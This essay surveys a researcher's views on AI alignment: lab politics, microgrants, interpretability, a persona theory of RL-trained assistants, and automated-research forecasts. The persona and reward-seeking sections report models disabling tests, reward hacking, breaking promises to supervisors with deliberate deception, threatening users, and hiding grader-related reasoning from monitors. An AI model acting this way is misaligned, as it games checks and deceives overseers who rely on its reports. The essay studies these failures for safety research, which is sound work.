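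This is a critic's paraphrase, so it is weaker evidence of Gao's view than one of his own notes, though it fits his criticism of "prosaic" alignment work. It would be unsurprising for a company to prefer research that improves its products. The important question is how much other safety research the company turns down as a result, which the paraphrase doesn't cover.

The dispute in that thread was about interpretability, which the critic worried would give capabilities researchers ideas. A reply argued that useful capabilities insights mostly come from a different level of description. For example, transformers, the design behind today's language models, came from thinking about how to run more computation in parallel. An important correction to how much text a model of a given size should train on came from fixing a mistake in an earlier method. The reply compared interpretability to befriending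 random citizens to run an economy, when studying interest rates and tariffs would help more. It allowed that this could change once interpretability works better. For now, someone choosing a direction can reasonably argue that interpretability does more for safety than for capabilities, but that argument rests partly on the field not having succeeded yet.

In 2026 Gao publicly criticised his employer, OpenAI, for signing a contract with the US Department of War after expressing solidarity with Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the department over how the military could use its model Claude. Gao argued that OpenAI's conduct was bad even if its contract was no weaker on safety. He wrote that if the only difference was that the department wanted a Snickers bar and Anthropic refused to provide one, it would still be "a huge dick move" for OpenAI to declare solidarity and then sign and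 provide the Snickers bar.

The example separates honesty towards a rival from the safety of the contract terms, so pointing to good terms doesn't answer Gao. Most replies were about tactics. One commenter said OpenAI had "genuinely outplayed" Anthropic. Another couldn't see what Anthropic should have done differently, especially once the government had threatened to label it a supply-chain risk. A third thought it should have negotiated before the threat became public, built trust and taken a stand later from a stronger position. Someone answered that a customer who won't put a limit in the contract is unlikely to respect it afterwards. One reader objected to judging the affair as a game, and wanted to know what had happened and when before drawing lessons.

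### Small grants for unusual ideas

Gao's $10,000 microgrants make it easier to attempt work that neither labs nor universities reward. The short application also suits his view that researchers are often confused about what they should be doing until halfway through a project. One reader said this is why grant proposals feel fake to them, since they write down their current best plan without expecting to follow it.

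When Gao asked whether such grants would be useful, someone who had just run an alignment seminar said the money would make a huge difference to some promising people they had met there. An independent researcher said they would apply "in a heartbeat", because $10,000 would free up time they now spend getting by. These replies show that people want the money, but they give less evidence about whether there is really good work that nobody already funds, which Gao also asked.

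The main objection was adverse selection. An easy application attracts people whom other funders have turned down, and a funder can't learn much about them in a few minutes. The reader who raised this thought the programme could still be worthwhile if the best outcomes were good enough. Another reader had given about $10,000 to someone who went on to discover glitch tokens, strings of text that make language models misbehave. This reader advised Gao to look for capable people through his network instead of taking applications, partly because many small applicants would be a lot of trouble.

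Gao launched the programme with open applications anyway. Manifund, which helps fund AI safety projects, reported in its July 2026 post *Find funding, fast* that Gao asked for help with logistics, sent a document to review and launched the same day. He had already made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical safety work. In his call for proposals, he asks for ideas that are "big if true" and rejects "typical academia incremental paperslop". He doesn't expect to run short of money and plans to judge each application on whether it deserves funding, so applicants aren't competing for a fixed number of places.

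Manifund has since treated the programme as a pilot. It has long given individuals budgets to hand out as grants, and in *Regranting in 2026* it says it would like employees of AI labs, who now have more money to give, to fund part of their own budgets. It cites the $143,000 its grantmakers gave in 2023 to start the research group Timaeus as evidence that a few early grants can justify a whole programme. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million. Manifund calculates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total. The figure comes from a fundraising appeal and measures how much money the group attracted, not how much its research achieved.

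Gao's first ten grants totaled $100,000. If one small grant in fifty turned out as well as Timaeus, ten grants would have an 18 per cent chance of including such a success. He would need to make 35 grants, costing $350,000, to have roughly even odds of one.

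## Judging alignment plans and forecasts of automated research

Gao says he thinks basically no alignment plan is very likely to succeed, but that repeating this in every sentence would tell people little and hurt motivation. So he gets enthusiastic about plans that "at least try to solve a substantial part of the real problem" as he sees it. He posted this partly so that people wouldn't mistake his enthusiasm for confidence in a plan or for a belief that catastrophe is unlikely.

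People can apply this test and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what the real problem is. Gao describes a common argument in which one person claims that method X solves problem P and another doubts it. Their disagreement involves a subproblem Q, which he thinks goes unmentioned in 90 per cent of cases. The first person considers Q easy and means that X solves P once someone has solved Q. The second considers Q hard and thinks the claim is that X solves P by solving Q.

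Suppose two people are judging a plan to make a superhuman AI honest by having experts grade its answers. Experts can only grade answers they can check, so the plan works only if honesty on those answers carries over to the rest. Both people think that grading has an 80 per cent chance of working if honesty does carry over. If one thinks the carry-over has a 90 per cent chance of happening and the other thinks it has a 5 per cent chance, they will put the whole plan's chances at 72 and 4 per cent. They disagree only about the carry-over, but they could spend a long time arguing about grading without noticing that they agree about it.

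### Working without feedback

Gao also describes two people who agree that progress without empirical feedback is really hard but draw opposite conclusions. One decides that researchers should get feedback wherever possible. The other points out that close to catastrophe, nobody can run the experiment that matters, so researchers have to find ways to make progress without feedback.

In another note, Gao describes AI development as a race between capabilities research and alignment research. Capabilities research finishes when someone builds an AI that could cause an existential catastrophe, and alignment research finishes when someone knows how to align that AI. Alignment has to finish first, so feedback that arrives only when the race ends is too late. Gao thinks there is a worryingly large chance that alignment won't finish first.

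The 2026 LessWrong post *PSA* started a long argument by claiming that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. One commenter counted a few hundred people, including many who study today's models, and called it a huge mistake to think that incremental work doesn't help. Another accepted that untested theory has a poor track record, but argued that testing alignment on a superintelligence requires building the system that kills us.

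A historical example from the thread suggests a middle way. Before anyone had built a self-sustaining nuclear reactor, physicists knew that a chain reaction would grow exponentially once each generation of neutrons was larger than the last. They couldn't calculate the ratio between successive generations from first principles, but they knew to measure it and that the threshold was 1.0. Alignment researchers can run many tests on weaker models, but they have no agreed measure of how close a model is to the point where those tests stop being informative.

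### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability might provide some of that warning, but researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from fully reverse-engineering networks, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now chooses an intermediate goal on the way to safe AGI and a "proxy task" that gives feedback, such as finding a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet can tell when it's being tested, in which directly adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

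Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in late 2025. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks that if people know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails.

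As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's work with the 2022 "IOI" paper, which needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour. His team's sparse models, the source of the bracket-counting circuit, do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is imperfect, since his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the IOI paper studied an existing one. He also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation he can think of.

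The main objection in the replies came from a commenter who argued that fully understanding a capable AI is impossible. Such an AI contains a huge amount of detail about the world, and to be sure of any answer about it, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious if Gao would settle for good but incomplete explanations, but still wanted researchers to continue most of the ambitious projects.

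A better argument for Gao's side came from someone who also likes pragmatic work. If developers use an interpretability tool to detect bad behaviour and then optimise against what it finds, they also reward models for hiding the behaviour from the tool. Deeper understanding may let developers fix the cause instead. Ambitious work could therefore achieve more, but only if it succeeds in time. Gao's test for plans doesn't include time, which Google DeepMind has good reason to care about because most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps.

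### The theory of assistant personas

Gao's theory of assistant personas tries to identify the hard part of aligning models that companies train the way they do now. It has four steps:

1. Supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce example text, produces a character such as Claude that mostly tries to help.
2. Telling the model that this character is superhuman doesn't make it so, because the character can't do anything the underlying model can't. In practice, developers add superhuman skill through heavy RL on tasks that a computer can check.
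3. RL rewards whatever works, so the new skill comes without the character's scruples.
4. The character then has to use a skill that it doesn't fully understand, and good intentions don't tell it when to distrust the skill.

Gao asks readers to imagine a completely benevolent person who spends a long time in a business simulator and comes out with superhuman intuitions about how to get people to hand over money. Some of those intuitions are manipulative. Ignoring them would waste a valuable ability, but following them safely takes judgement, and more of it if the business instinct has become good at making profitable acts seem kind to the rest of the mind. He compares this to revolutions that fail because their leaders are incorruptible but don't know how to wield power.

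Gao thinks this is why Claude sometimes disables the tests it is supposed to pass. In his view, the character would prefer to do the right thing, but it relies on a "savant ability" to spot changes that make the tests pass. By contrast, he says, many others think a good enough character will simply absorb the new skills.

The theory also reverses Gao's position in an older quick take, where he argued that language models were harmless because they generalised poorly. He said then that the training objective couldn't be the main reason, since models trained with RL were harmless too. He now attributes their harmlessness mostly to the supervised objective and expects intense RL on its own to produce the failures that alignment researchers originally predicted.

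Gao makes three predictions:

- Claude will lie and reward hack more in areas where it had a lot of RL.
- Adding chess games to a language model's training data will make it almost no better at answering questions about chess in words.
- Suppose developers train a model on good behaviour under a "good" label and bad behaviour under an "evil" label, and nearly all its programming examples are evil ones. Asked a hard programming question under the good label, it will give an evil answer and deny doing so.

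The chess prediction best distinguishes the two views, because a character that absorbs every skill should be able to talk about the chess it has learned.

### Objections to the persona theory

One commenter argued that no language model had ever been robustly aligned, so RL couldn't have corrupted a good character. They pointed to failures from before the heavy use of RL. Another reader described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had threatened users and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Gao replied that RL is a particularly big source of misalignment but not the only one, and that Bing was strange even among versions of GPT-4.

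The same commenter thought that a robustly aligned model would be easy to keep aligned. After each attempt at a task, the model would report whether it had cheated, and developers would exclude the attempts where it had from training. Gao replied, "this won't work!", because the model's character may not know whether it cheated. Similarly, a person with an uncanny sense of what to say to get others to agree might need a lot of effort to work out whether they are manipulating people.

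The commenter replied that each training step changes the whole model, so a model that starts out aligned and reviews its own work should notice if it cheats. This repeats Gao's dispute about hidden subproblems. The commenter claims that flagging works if someone has already produced a robustly aligned model that recognises its own cheating, but Gao thinks that recognising it is the hard part. The commenter agreed that the scheme fails if the model starts out somewhat misaligned, and said that every public model does.

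Another reader added that cheating often begins with motivated reasoning about what the user really wanted, so training favours models that lean towards permissive readings of the request. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 successful attempts are cheats, and that the model flags 40 of them, which are then removed. Cheats make up only 10 of the remaining 960 attempts, about 1 per cent, but all 10 are of a kind the model fails to recognise, and training reinforces them along with the honest work.

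Another suggestion was to let the model refuse rewards that go against its conscience. Gao thought this wouldn't be enough either. He imagined a good person wearing a headset that always gives truthful answers about how to make the most money, without regard for morality. Advice that looks innocent could still lead the person to a position where the only profitable move is immoral. The person could ignore the headset, but would then lose to people who follow its advice.

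### Evidence from reward-seeking models

The best recent evidence on what RL does to a model's motives comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or whatever it thinks the grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. These usually look the same, so the team changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Their measure for a feature *f* is

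grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't − rate of *f* when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The team measured the gap in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training, and found that it tended to grow as training went on.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of promise-breaking:

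| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in RL** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late in RL** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later on. The growth was less consistent elsewhere. On two of the four main coding tests, the gap grew clearly against only some rival authorities.

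These results support Gao's claim that heavy RL is a major source of misalignment. They don't test his claim about a well-meaning character that loses control of its skills, because the o3 versions had no safety training to give them such a character. They also don't compare areas with more and less RL, as his first prediction requires. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late model described its plan as explicit deception and then carried it out. That model knew it was cheating and could have flagged it, but lacked the motivation to do so.

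Other evidence better fits Gao's reply about flagging. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for environments that are easier and harder to exploit, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So a model can use information about its grader without mentioning it. In such cases, an interpretability tool could detect what the model's report leaves out, although training against the tool would again give the model an incentive to hide that information.

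Anthropic's *persona selection model* starts from a premise much like Gao's. It compares a language model to an author or actor who can portray a vast range of characters, including the assistant. But Anthropic also worries that longer and more intensive training after the initial text prediction will make AI systems less like characters. Gao's theory describes one way that could happen.

### The case against an explosive speed-up

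The time researchers have to settle these questions depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a 2025 quick take, Gao said he had become more sceptical of recursive self-improvement. He expected AI to make some research tasks 100 times faster and many twice as fast, but to be useless for many others.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why the slow tasks matter most. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

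S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a task that takes 10 per cent of the time becomes 100 times faster, S = 1/(0.9 + 0.001) = 1.11. Even if the task took no time, S would rise only to 1/0.9, which also rounds to 1.11. If another 50 per cent of the work also becomes twice as fast and the remaining 40 per cent doesn't change, S = 1/(0.001 + 0.25 + 0.4), or about 1.5.

Gao thinks the true gain is somewhat larger, because people do more of a task when it takes less effort. If AI can review the literature in minutes, researchers will review it more thoroughly.

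He also doubts that anything special happens when AI can first replace a human researcher. He expects the AI to cost more than the person at first. Even at equal cost, he argues, a company that already divides its money sensibly between staff and computing power would gain little from being able to substitute computing power for staff. There would be some gain because hiring is slow and inefficient, but he doesn't think it could justify a workforce ten times larger. Large teams also slow themselves down. He adds that each doubling of efficiency is harder to find than the last, and that ten times more computing power made GPT-4.5 only modestly better than GPT-4. One of his biggest uncertainties is whether large numbers of AI systems would work together much better than people do.

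### A reply that expects fifteen times faster progress

One commenter replied with a detailed estimate for the period after full automation, drawing heavily on Tom Davidson's then-unpublished work. The commenter assumed that a leading company would use a sixth of its computing power to run 15,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and working 60 times as fast. The factor of 60 is the product of longer hours (3x), faster thinking (5x), better coordination (2x) and switching to cheaper, faster models where possible (2x). The company's 3,000 human researchers would be equivalent to about 600 of the best humans.

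Since extra researchers partly get in each other's way, the commenter raised the ratio of their numbers to the power 0.55:

(15,000/600)^0.55 × 60 ≈ 350

Research also needs experiments, which use computing power. The commenter gave labour and computing power equal weight, so that progress grows with the square root of each. With computing power fixed, 350 times as much labour makes progress about 19 times faster (√350). The commenter's median estimate was 15 times faster.

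The speedup depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour's exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same workforce would speed up progress only about sixfold, and at 0.6 the speedup would be more than thirtyfold. Gao's point about bottlenecks also applies here, except that after full automation the main bottleneck is experiments instead of people.

The commenter expected the first year to bring a millionfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. That would equal about five years of progress at the then-current rate. They gave a one-in-four chance that the increase would be less than about 300-fold, and a one-in-four chance that it would be more than a trillionfold. They assumed full automation in about 2029, a company that goes as fast as it can, and no sabotage by people or AI systems.

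Another reader asked what would happen if the company produced only 30 per cent of the algorithmic progress it relied on and the rest came from outside at the old speed. If work on that 30 per cent went fifteen times faster, overall progress would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 15, or 5.2 times the old rate. The commenter thought the leading companies produced most of the progress themselves, but agreed that losing outside ideas could slow progress substantially.

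Gao and the commenter disagree less than it seems from their numbers. Both expect progress to speed up gradually as automation advances. Gao applies Amdahl's law to the years when AI still can't do some of the work, while the commenter's estimate starts after those years. They do disagree about how cheap AI researchers will be when they arrive and how much room for improvement will be left.

### The AI winter and the position in late 2026

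In May 2025 or earlier, Gao guessed that there was a 40 per cent chance of an AI winter. In another note, he said that people around him weren't taking the possibility of an AI bubble seriously enough. He argued that AI could still be important after a crash, just as the internet survived the dot-com crash. But a crash would affect how much money people should save, whether lab employees should sell their shares, and how loudly anyone should predict that AGI is coming soon. He expected public opinion to flip from thinking AGI inevitable to thinking it impossible.

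One reader would have been "utterly unsurprised" by a crash within two years but doubted it would delay AI by as much as ten years. This reader thought bubbles mostly wipe out careless investment and leave a few strong companies with more resources. Google and Amazon, for example, came through the dot-com crash well.

By December 2026, the slowdown hadn't come. Gao had also warned against expecting more jumps like the one from RL for reasoning, but progress so far has been faster than that warning suggested. Forecasts of automated research have become much bolder. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reluctantly put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. If he is right, the commenter's scenario could begin slightly early.

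Gao's prediction that AI would increasingly help human researchers has held up well, including in his own work with coding agents. Willison (2026), commenting on OpenAI's account of how its researchers use such agents, called 2026 the year the practice took off there. But heavy use doesn't show how much faster the research goes. By Amdahl's law, a fifteenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI can't accelerate originally took less than a fifteenth of the total time.
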